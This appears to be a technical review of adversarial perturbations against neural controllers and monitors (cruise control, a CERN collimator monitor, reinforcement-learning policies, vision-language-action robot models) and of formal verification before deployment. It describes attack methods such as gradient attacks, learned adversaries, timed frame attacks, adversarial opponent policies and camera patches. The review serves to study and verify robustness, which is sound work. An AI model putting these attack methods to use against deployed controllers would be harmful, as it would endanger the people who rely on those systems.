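# Small input changes in sequential control and monitoring models, and formal verification before deployment

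## What sequential decision systems are and what it means to attack or verify one

A sequential decision system makes repeated decisions on inputs that arrive over time, and its earlier inputs or decisions affect later ones. Engineers train neural networks for such work in self-driving vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance and the monitoring of large machines. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a well-trained classifier mislabel it, and researchers have since found similar inputs for networks that read sensor data or control machines. An attack is a search for such a harmful change, while formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that none exists within stated limits.

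### A cruise controller and its parts

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it when the car ahead is too close. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a test case in a yearly comparison of verification tools. Every 0.1 seconds, a small neural network receives five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. It returns one number, an acceleration command.

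The *state* is the true condition of both cars, six numbers in all: a position, a velocity and an acceleration for each. The *observation* is what the network receives, which here leaves out both accelerations. The *action* is the acceleration command. The *plant* is the physical system under control, which engineers describe by equations of motion. For each car they read (a prime marks a rate of change):

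position′ = velocity
velocity′ = acceleration
acceleration′ = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · velocity²

The last term is air drag. Because of the factor of 2, the car takes about half a second to get most of the way to a newly commanded acceleration.

The safety rule requires a gap to the car ahead of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the car's own speed, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The test starts with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. The car ahead then suddenly slows, and the rule has to hold for five seconds, or 50 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues describe this as a check for collisions, but the rule is much stricter, because a car can break it while still 50 metres behind the car ahead.

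State and observation can come apart. Suppose the true gap is 50 metres and the radar reading is 3 metres too long. The car has already broken the rule, while the observation of 53 metres satisfies it. The network computes its command from 53 and the cars move on from 50. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built their formal model on this split: an adversary alters only the observation, and the environment carries on from the true state. With s for the state, o for the observation and a for the action, one step of the loop is

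o_t = h(s_t) + δ_t,  a_t = π(o_t),  s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

where h picks out what the sensors measure, δ is the error, π is the controller (also called the policy) and f is the plant.

### Controllers, monitors and memory

A *controller*'s output changes its next input. If the network brakes the car, the gap to the vehicle ahead changes, and so does the next radar reading. An error in one reading therefore affects later readings, and under some conditions the error grows over time.

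A *monitor* reads a stream of measurements and outputs a label, a forecast or an alarm, but does not act. CERN has one at the Large Hadron Collider, where bent crystals deflect stray particles into an absorber and experts must rotate each crystal to the right angle. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies the network that labels the readings of two beam-loss detectors during this rotation. The label does not move the crystal, so a wrong label does not itself change the next reading. People can still act on the label, however, and so affect later readings. One of the two main risks that Fink and colleagues list is that a false "channeling" label (the label for a well-aligned crystal) leads to an early end of the scan.

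The same car can contain both a control model and a monitoring model. For example, *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes a safety monitor for a neural cruise controller with a radar sensor.

The cruise network above has no memory, so earlier events affect its output only through the current positions and speeds of the cars. Other models store information about earlier inputs, and how they store it determines how long a disturbed reading can cause harm.

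- The CERN network reads a *sliding window*, the most recent W samples from each detector. A disturbed sample sits in W successive windows and then drops out for good.
- A *recurrent network* keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it with each new input. A disturbance has no fixed date on which its influence ends.
- In a model with *attention*, the network computes a weight for each earlier input and combines the inputs by those weights. Since the weights depend on the inputs too, one disturbed reading can also alter how much the others count.

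Memory can be simpler than any of these. Sasaki and colleagues include VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of nine networks, one for each advisory the pilot may have received a second earlier. The previous advisory determines which network issues the next one, so a single wrong advisory changes which network makes the following decision.

### Perturbations, budgets and threat models

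A *perturbation* δ is a change to the model's input, and the *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change allowed. For a network f, an undisturbed input x and a set S of acceptable outputs, the property to check is:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  f(x + δ) ∈ S

For a classifier, S usually contains only the label the network gives to x itself. An *adversarial perturbation* is a δ within the budget that moves the output outside S, and the resulting input is a *counterexample*.

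The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. The choice of norm matters a lot for sequences. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any value, so an L∞ budget of 1 metre allows all 50 distance readings in the cruise test to be wrong by a metre each. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. An L2 budget of 1 metre over the whole run allows one reading to be wrong by a metre, or all 50 by about 14 centimetres each.

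Each input to a controller depends on earlier actions, so x isn't known in advance and the property must cover whole runs. For every allowed starting state and every sequence δ_1, …, δ_T in which each δ_t is within the budget, the state must stay in the safe set up to step T.

The *threat model* is the stated set of input changes considered possible, together with what the attacker knows. An attacker without access to the network's weights has a harder search, but a proof holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every δ in the set. The size of the set is a matter of judgement. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible limit on the changes reveals little about real robustness, while a very large one allows changes so great that a different output may be correct.

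Fink and colleagues show what a careful threat model looks like. They start from two physical causes: electronic noise, which is independent in each detector, and fluctuations of the beam, which hit both detectors together. The perturbation at time t in detector c is

δ_{t,c} = ε_c^com · u_t + ε_c^ind · v_{t,c}

where u and v can take any value between −1 and 1, u is common to both detectors, and the budgets differ by detector because their noise does. For the independent part they derive the budget from the noise's standard deviation. They also require consistency over time: a sample that appears in many windows must carry the same perturbation in all of them.

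It also matters whether δ is added before or after preprocessing. The CERN software rescales each window to mean zero and standard deviation one before passing it to the network, so an attack applied after that step can produce inputs that no sensor signal could cause.

In the cruise test of Sasaki and colleagues, the starting positions and speeds vary, but the network receives exact values at every step, so there is no δ. A proof there covers a range of traffic situations with perfect sensors, which is useful but does not establish robustness to input changes.

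### Three sources of change

An attacker may choose δ, sensor noise may produce it at random, or surroundings such as fog and dirt may cause it. The formal property does not include the cause of δ, so Meng and colleagues treat weather and signal noise the same way as adversarial examples. A guarantee for every δ in the set therefore covers changes from all three sources, as long as they stay inside the set.

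A noise test draws random errors, runs the system and counts failures, so it measures only how often the system fails by chance. For example, a cruise controller might fail only if all 50 distance readings are too long. If each error is independent and equally likely to go either way, that happens about once in 10^15 runs, and a noise test will almost certainly miss it. An attacker can make all 50 readings too long every time, and so can a slightly misaligned radar mount.

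The worst-case guarantee is also incomplete, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and any finite budget leaves some of it out. With a budget of three standard deviations, a single reading falls outside the budget about 0.3% of the time, but about one in eight runs of 50 independent readings contains at least one that does.

The surroundings can also change the plant, and a bound on sensor error does not cover such changes. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues use a different mathematical model for altered masses or lengths. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, found this problem with a cruise controller they had trained on a simplified linear model of the two cars. On that model, their tool proved that the controller kept a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead braked hard, provided the car ahead started at 27 to 30 metres per second. When they switched to a continuous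 model with a small drag term, the tool reported violations in all six speed ranges they tried, including the three it had proved safe on the linear model.

### What attacks and proofs can settle

An attack can prove that a counterexample exists but can't rule one out. The usual attacks follow the network's gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, so they explore only some of the allowed inputs. When one fails, a better attack may still find a counterexample.

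A verifier can prove a property, return a counterexample, or do neither, in which case the run is *inconclusive*. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. Usage varies in the literature. Fink and colleagues call gradient attacks "sound but incomplete", meaning that the counterexamples are real but the search may miss some.

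Inconclusive verification runs come mostly from deliberate approximation. Finding the exact set of outputs a network can produce takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. Suppose the required gap is fixed at 52 metres and the smallest gap in any allowed run is 55. The property is true, but a verifier that can only establish that the gap never falls below 49 cannot prove it.

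Tran and colleagues measured how much longer exact verification takes than approximate verification on 45 collision-avoidance networks. For one property, their exact method settled every case in 1,371 seconds: the property holds for 42 networks and fails for 3. Their faster approximate method took 52 seconds and proved the property for 29 networks. The crudest method they ran took 3 seconds, proved it for 2 and left 43 unknown.

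The field treats a wrong answer as far worse than no answer. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for an inconclusive run, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce the counterexample, because anyone can check it by running the network once.

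Even that check is imprecise, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so in principle two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and a counterexample whose output qualifies only within a tolerance of 0.0001 can no longer override another tool's proof. Very close to the boundary, the result still depends on the software that runs the network.

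### Open loop and closed loop

That competition deals with *open-loop verification*, which means proving a property of the network alone for a set of inputs. *Closed-loop verification* means proving a property of the controller and the plant together over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives classifying noisy images correctly as an example of open-loop verification, and a car keeping a safe distance over some time horizon as an example of closed-loop verification.

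An open-loop property for the cruise controller might be that the network commands braking whenever the gap reading is below 40 metres and closing. A verifier could prove this and the car could still crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that approaches an obstacle already too fast for braking to help. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 75 metres to stop, so if it is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The mistake happened several decisions earlier, and only reasoning about the whole loop can catch it. A proof about a monitor that takes no actions doesn't need to model the plant, but it must still cover the whole input stream that the monitor remembers.

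Closed-loop proofs have stricter limits. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, determining exactly which states the system can reach is undecidable, so no verifier can be complete for all of them. Kresse and colleagues add that a certificate holds for the dynamics as modelled, and that a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe. Proofs are also limited in time. A proof covering the first five seconds does not cover the sixth unless the verifier can show that the set of reachable states has stopped growing.

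The kinds of evidence on these systems answer different questions:

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Under what conditions can a small input error grow, and how fast? |
| Attack experiment | Does this search find a harmful change within the budget? |
| Noise test | How often does random error of this kind cause a failure? |
| Physical trial or incident record | Has the failure occurred on real equipment? |
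| Open-loop proof | Can any allowed input produce a forbidden output? |
| Closed-loop proof | Can the modelled system reach an unsafe state within the stated time? |
| Statistical guarantee | How likely is a failure, if future cases resemble the sampled ones? |
| Industrial practice | What do developers and regulators check before use? |

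## Theory: why small input errors can grow over time

Small errors can add up in a system with memory or feedback. The easiest example is a monitor that stores a single number, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate exactly how far the errors add up.

### A monitor with one stored number

Suppose a monitor updates a running total h with each new reading x, and raises an alarm when h passes a threshold:

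h(t) = 0.9 · h(t−1) + x(t)

Each reading may shift by at most ε. Let δ(t) be the shift at step t and d(t) the resulting shift in h. Subtracting the undisturbed update from the disturbed one gives d(t) = 0.9 · d(t−1) + δ(t). Starting from d(0) = 0, after 20 readings

d(20) = δ(20) + 0.9 · δ(19) + 0.9² · δ(18) + … + 0.9^19 · δ(1)

Every weight is positive, so the total is largest when every reading shifts up by the full ε:

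ε · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^19) = ε · (1 − 0.9^20) / 0.1 ≈ 8.8ε

If each step multiplies the existing shift by 0.9 and adds a new error of ε, the total shift never exceeds 10ε, however long the run. If the factor is 1.05 instead, the shift after 20 steps is ε(1.05^20 − 1) / 0.05, or about 33ε, and it keeps growing without limit.

Random errors usually produce a much smaller deviation than the worst case. If the errors δ are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, each has variance ε²/3. The variances add with squared weights, so the standard deviation of d(20) is about 1.3ε, and the worst case is about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Fewer than one random run in 10^16 comes within 10% of the worst case, so random testing will practically never find it.

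| Readings | Worst shift (0.9) | Noise, standard deviation (0.9) | Worst shift (1.05) | Noise, standard deviation (1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1ε | 1.1ε | 5.5ε | 1.4ε |
| 10 | 6.5ε | 1.2ε | 12.6ε | 2.3ε |
| 20 | 8.8ε | 1.3ε | 33ε | 4.4ε |
| 50 | 9.9ε | 1.3ε | 209ε | 21ε |

Suppose normal readings are 1, so that h settles at 10, and ε is 0.1. The noise in h then has a standard deviation of 0.13. If an engineer sets the alarm threshold at 10.8, six standard deviations above normal, a noise test will produce almost no false alarms. But twenty consecutive readings of 1.1 raise h to 10.88 and set off the alarm, even though a 10% shift in each reading shifts h by only 9%. Adding up readings averages out independent errors but keeps coordinated ones almost in full, so a threshold based on noise leaves too little margin against coordinated errors.

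### Feedback, timing and memory

In a control loop, the plant itself can supply the memory. Take a plant whose distance s from its target grows by 20% per step unless the controller acts: s(t+1) = 1.2 · s(t) + a(t). Let the controller respond to its observation with a = −0.5 · (s + δ). Together they give

s(t+1) = 0.7 · s(t) − 0.5 · δ(t)

This has the same form as the monitor's update, and the largest lasting deviation is 0.5ε / (1 − 0.7), about 1.7ε. A controller's sensitivity to a single bad reading is a poor guide to how large this deviation can get. A controller with −0.25 in place of −0.5 reacts half as strongly to a bad reading, but its loop has a coefficient of 0.95, so the deviation can reach 5ε. With −2, the coefficient is −0.8, and the deviation can reach 10ε if the errors alternate in sign.

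*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this kind of growth in controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It uses the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which two nearby runs separate, so that their distance grows roughly as e^(λt). In simulated walking and running tasks, all three training methods produced controllers with a positive exponent, and runs that began 0.0001 apart diverged exponentially. In some other tasks, nearby runs converged. The diverging runs still stayed in a region of high reward, just as two simulated walkers can fall out of step while both keep walking. The test changed the true state once and did not alter the sensor readings.

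The timing of a disturbance also matters. In the 0.9 monitor, the newest of 20 readings has a weight of 1 and the oldest has a weight of 0.14. An attacker who can alter only five readings can cause an error of 4.1ε by choosing the last five, but only 0.8ε by choosing the first five. With 1.05 instead of 0.9, the first reading has the largest weight.

A physical deadline can make a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Suppose the car from the earlier example, which needs 75 metres to stop, should brake 90 metres from an obstacle. At 3 metres per decision, six wrong decisions in a row make the crash unavoidable, but the same six errors half a kilometre away do little harm. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack by Lin and colleagues that alters only some time steps and steers the controller towards a state chosen in advance. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational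 Perturbations* (2022) bounds the expected safety cost of disturbing a single step. The bound depends partly on how close the system is to an unsafe state, so a controller that stays further from unsafe states limits the harm one false reading can do.

How long a recurrent network keeps an early change depends on its weights and inputs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a widely used type. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, write the update of its stored values c as

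c(t+1) = f(t) · c(t) + (a term for new information)

The forget gate f(t), a number between 0 and 1, takes the place of the 0.9. If the gate stays at 0.99, 82% of an early change remains after 20 steps, and if it stays at 0.5, about one millionth remains. Because the network computes the gate from its current input and hidden state, a disturbed input can also change how long earlier disturbances last.

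### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. If γ is 0.99 and every step earns 1, the value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

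Zhang and colleagues add their adversary, ν, to this setup. It picks a false state from an allowed set B(s), so the policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). Everything else still depends on the true state s. They call the result a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP.

For a fixed policy, the value Ṽ under the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ · Ṽ(s′)]

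A program can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. This gives the exact worst case when the number of states is small, but continuous sensor readings require approximation.

The analysis assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, is not random and does not change over time. This restriction does not weaken an attacker facing a fixed policy without memory. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its action is the choice of false state and its reward is the negative of the controller's. The best strategy in such a process needs neither memory nor randomness. The assumption does matter if the controller is recurrent, or if the attacker may disturb only a few steps and has to keep count. The analysis also assumes that the undisturbed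 policy receives the full state, but the cruise controller never receives the two accelerations.

A three-state example shows how much changes under attack. The states form a ring. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it to the next one. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

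| Policy | Value without attack | Value under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 from every state | 0 from every state |
| Choose at random | 50 from every state | 50 from every state |
| Always stay | 0 from state 1, 100 from 2 and 3 | the same |
| Always move on | about 33 from every state | the same |

The best ordinary policy loses all its reward, because the adversary presents state 2 when the system is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. Every deterministic policy does worse than random choice from at least one starting state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as random choice from every starting state.

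The example has no optimal policy. To collect 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay there, whatever the adversary presents. If it sometimes moves on when it observes state 1, the adversary presents state 1 everywhere and the policy loses reward. If it never moves on when it observes state 1, it earns nothing when it starts there, whereas choosing at random earns 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies that use the history of observations might do better, but leave them to later work.

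This adversary is extreme because it can make the observation worthless. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes instead that the true state and every allowed false one share the same best action. Under that assumption, an optimal robust policy does exist, and it is deterministic and the same as the ordinary optimal policy. The paper argues that exceptions are rare in practice. For a car, though, the exceptions include the distances at which the best action switches from cruising to braking, which may be rare but matter most.

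Even where the assumption holds, a trained network only approximates the optimal policy. Many training methods reduce the Bellman error, which is the difference between the estimated value of an action and the reward plus the estimated value one step later. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) proves that, in some decision processes, the worst-case error in the value estimates can be arbitrarily many times larger than the average Bellman error, even when that average is tiny. An attacker can search for the inputs where the value estimates are most wrong. Because a best policy may not exist under attack, *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) instead bounds how far its method falls short of the attack-free optimum, provided that rewards and next states change smoothly with the state.

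### Bounds on the lost value

Zhang and colleagues also bound the value that the worst adversary can take from a given policy:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of actions. It is 0 if the false state leaves the action probabilities unchanged and 1 if the two distributions no longer overlap. The bound reduces a question about whole runs to one about single decisions, which an engineer can try to answer from the network alone.

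The drawback is a very large constant. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 100 steps. The policy can choose wrongly at each step, and each wrong choice can spoil roughly the next 100, which is why the formula contains a square. In the three-state example, α is 19,802. The best ordinary policy switches its action completely under attack, so D is 1 and the bound is also 19,802, although the true loss is 100, the most any policy could lose there. The bound is informative in this example only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

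For deterministic controllers such as the cruise network, any change in the acceleration command raises D to 1, because two different commands do not overlap as distributions. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse a version that adds Gaussian noise to the action. For small changes, D is then proportional to the shift in the command divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

A tighter bound comes from Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They use the *value function range*, the gap in value between the best and the worst state without an attack:

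loss ≤ D · [γ · range + 2 · max|R|] / (1−γ)

In the three-state example every state has the value 100, so the range is 0 and the bound falls to 200. The remaining factor of two allows for negative rewards. The example has none, and without that factor the bound would equal the true loss. If the best and worst states differed by the full 100, the bound would be 10,100, still about half the original bound. A small range means the controller can recover from any state. A walking robot that can't get up after a fall, for example, has a large range.

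Both bounds shrink as the policy becomes less sensitive to its input. Zhang and colleagues use theirs to justify training for low sensitivity, which reduced the losses under attack in their simulations. But a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. The gentle controller with −0.25 is less sensitive than the one with −0.5, but its deviation under attack is three times as large. In the extreme case, a policy that ignores its observations has no loss from an attack on them, but it also can't use them to steer.

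For physical systems, it may seem more natural to measure how far an action or a state moves than how much two distributions overlap. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If each step of the controlled system multiplies a small difference by up to L, the effect on total discounted reward is proportional to 1 + γL + (γL)² + …, which is finite only if γL is below 1. With L = 1.05 and γ = 0.99, γL is 1.04 and the sum diverges. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) shows by example that the value function may not be Lipschitz even if the plant, the reward and the policy all are. In that case, the average distance between two policies' actions cannot in general bound the difference in their performance.

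### Attacking a recurrent network as a control problem

A control engineer picks inputs that drive a plant to a desired state. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat an attack in the same way: the recurrent network is the plant, the hidden state is its state and the perturbation is the control input. They compare two copies of the network in continuous time, one with the original inputs and one with disturbed inputs. The difference e between their hidden states obeys

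de/dt = A · e + B · δ

where A describes how strongly the hidden state affects its own change, and B how strongly the input does. This is the one-number monitor again, with matrices that vary over time.

Their simplest attack chooses the sign of each input shift to push the hidden state away from the correct label as fast as possible at that moment. It requires the network's weights, the current input and the current hidden state, but no future inputs, so an attacker could in principle add the disturbance to a live signal.

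Deka and colleagues show that the separation between the two copies is at most a constant times G · e^K, where G sums the influence of the disturbed inputs and K sums the strength of the hidden state's influence on itself. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the recurrent weights but linearly with the input weights. Because K is never negative, the bound grows over time even when errors die out. For the continuous-time version of the 0.9 monitor, the bound is 148ε after 20 steps, while the true worst case is about 8.6ε.

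They get a tighter estimate from the *matrix measure*, a growth rate that can be negative. For a model that stores one number, this is the coefficient A, which is −0.1 for the 0.9 monitor and +0.05 for the 1.05 monitor. They prove that if the matrix measure of −A is negative at all times and for all differences, some perturbation makes the hidden states move steadily apart, and an existing difference keeps growing after the disturbance stops. The 1.05 monitor meets this condition. A network whose hidden values must stay between −1 and 1 can't meet it everywhere, because exponential growth would soon make the difference larger than that range allows. It can meet the condition for some hidden states and for a limited time, which may be long enough to change a label.

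An attacker who knows the whole input in advance can plan the whole sequence of disturbances. Deka and colleagues wrote this as an optimal control problem that rewards a wrong final label and penalises large disturbances. They solved it for a tiny network that sorts sine waves by period. The planned disturbance changed sign at about the same times as the step-by-step one. Both produced the wrong label with more than 94% confidence, so knowing the input in advance gave the attacker little advantage in this example.

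They also attacked a network that recognises human activities from nine channels of accelerometer and gyroscope data and correctly classifies 93% of undisturbed test signals. Shifting each value by at most 0.15, the attack changed the label for 85% to 100% of correctly classified signals in five of the six activities, but for only 21% of those recorded while a person was lying down. A network's robustness to shifts of the same size can thus vary widely with the kind of input.

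### When errors die out

Whether errors grow depends on the particular network and plant, and engineers can check it. A system is *contracting* if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other at an exponential rate, wherever they start. Bonassi and colleagues use a related property, *incremental input-to-state stability*, which also covers runs with different inputs. For two runs a and b it requires

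‖h_a(t) − h_b(t)‖ ≤ β(initial difference, t) + g(largest input difference so far)

where β shrinks to zero over time and g, the gain function, is zero when the inputs are equal. For the 0.9 monitor, β is 0.9^t times the initial difference and g is 10ε. The 1.05 monitor has no such g. With ε = 0.1 and normal readings of 1, h can therefore never reach 11, so an alarm threshold of 11 is safe from false alarms within the budget for a run of any length.

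Bonassi and colleagues collect conditions on the weights that guarantee this stability for LSTMs and three other types of recurrent network. The conditions are inequalities, and a penalty during training can push the network to satisfy them. When they hold, a gain can also be calculated from the weights, though it is usually pessimistic. Simulating many runs gives a smaller gain, but this is only an estimate.

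A guaranteed limit on the gain may still be too high to be useful, and lowering it by forgetting faster leaves the monitor fewer readings to combine. Raising the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.99 lets the monitor combine about 100 readings instead of 10, but it also raises the gain from 10 to 100. Dividing the total by 100 to get an average brings the gain back to 1, but shrinks the signal by the same factor. The average suppresses random noise better than one over 10 readings would, but it still passes on a steady offset in full.

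Bonassi and colleagues study networks used as plant models, and they warn against forcing a network to be stable when the plant is unstable near an operating point. An upright pendulum, for example, falls over without control, so a stable network would model it badly. A stable network also does not ensure a stable loop. In the feedback example, a controller that multiplies its input by −2.5 has no memory, but it gives the loop a coefficient of −1.3, so any deviation grows without limit. With −0.5, the coefficient is 0.7, and a deviation that starts within 1.7ε stays within it. This range is an *invariant set*, a region the system cannot leave once inside. Finding one requires a model of the plant as well as the network.

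## Simulated and laboratory attacks on controllers

Researchers began to attack trained controllers in 2017, starting with ones that play Atari video games. These controllers receive screen images and choose joystick moves. Researchers later attacked controllers for simulated walking robots, and then for robot arms that follow written instructions.

### First attacks on game-playing policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four games with three learning algorithms, then altered every frame using the fast gradient sign method. This method computes the network's gradient once and shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that makes the policy's top-ranked action less likely. With pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level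 in an 8-bit image, which is too small to deliver through a camera, so an attacker would need access to the pixel values inside the software. Scores also fell, though usually by less, when the attacker did not know the policy's weights and computed the changes on a separately trained policy.

In their 2020 paper on false observations, Zhang and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to a full grey level and used ten gradient steps instead of one to find the changes. Under this attack, their ordinary Pong policy went from winning every point to losing every point.

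An attacker can succeed by altering only some frames. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used the victim's estimate of future reward to choose which frames of Pong to alter, which reduced the number they needed. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the policy scored one action much higher than the others, because a wrong move is then likely to lose a lot of reward. In five Atari games, altering about a quarter of the frames this way did as much damage as altering all of them.

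### Attackers that plan ahead

An attacker who changes each action as much as possible can waste most of the effort, because a different action is not necessarily a harmful one. In the feedback loop from the theory section, s(t+1) = 0.7 · s(t) − 0.5 · δ(t), a reading error of ε in either direction changes the action by 0.5ε. If the attacker alternates between readings that are too high and too low, the errors mostly cancel and s swings by about 0.3ε around its target. If the errors all have the same sign, s drifts about 1.7ε away from its target.

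An attacker who targets long-run return can also use steps that do not lower the controller's immediate reward, such as letting a car gain speed well before it reaches an obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked the controllers of simulated robots by giving them false observations. One attack picks the false observation that changes the action most. Another first learns to estimate the long-run reward that follows each action, then picks the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimate.

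Their theorem that an attacker of a fixed policy faces an ordinary decision process suggested training the attacker by reinforcement learning. Most of the same team did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), where they trained a second network to choose the sensor errors. This attacker does not need the victim's weights, but it must run the victim many times. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose the direction in which to push the victim's action, then used a gradient search on the victim to find sensor errors that push it that way.

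The table gives average scores for walking and running robots that learned with PPO, a standard training method. The budget is the largest shift allowed in any sensor value, as a fraction of that value's standard deviation.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Estimated reward | Learned attacker (2021) | Sun and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
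| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, random noise lowers the score by a third, and an attack that seeks the largest change in action lowers it by 55%. The attack by Sun and colleagues lowers it by 95% with the same budget. The choice of attack therefore matters as much as the budget, and a robustness score means little unless the attack is named.

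The attack by Sun and colleagues has its largest advantage over the 2021 attack on Ant, which has 111 sensor values but only 8 motor commands. Their trained network searches over the 8 commands, while the 2021 attacker has to learn a shift for all 111 sensor values, which probably explains the larger gap. On HalfCheetah, however, the 2021 attacker did slightly more damage. Its best possible version is unbeatable in theory, but a trained network only approximates that version, so a careful evaluation runs several attacks and reports the worst result.

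### Harmful observations without false readings

All of these attacks falsify what the controller observes. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) changed the opponent instead. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a second humanoid has to block it. They froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% of the runner's training time.

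The new blocker fell over and stayed on the ground, moving its limbs in odd ways. It won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then won almost every game against the new blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. The odd movements had therefore worked by affecting the runner through its observations rather than by physically getting in its way.

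Every reading the runner received was accurate, so the input change δ was zero at every step. A proof covering all sensor errors up to some ε, however large, would not have covered this failure unless it also covered the states that such an opponent can bring about. The same problem arises when an attacker puts an object in front of a robot's camera, because the camera reports the scene correctly.

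### Robot models that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA and π0 are two widely tested examples. Most published attacks on these models use a *patch*, a printed or rendered picture that the attacker places in view of the camera. The attacker can choose its colours freely, so a patch is a visible object rather than a small change, even if it covers only a few percent of the image.

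LIBERO, the usual simulated test, has four groups of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Attack papers often define "attack success rate" as the share of runs in which the robot fails its task. Robots also fail without any attack, and they fail more often when something unfamiliar lies on the table. An attack success rate therefore needs two baselines, one with no patch and one with a harmless patch.

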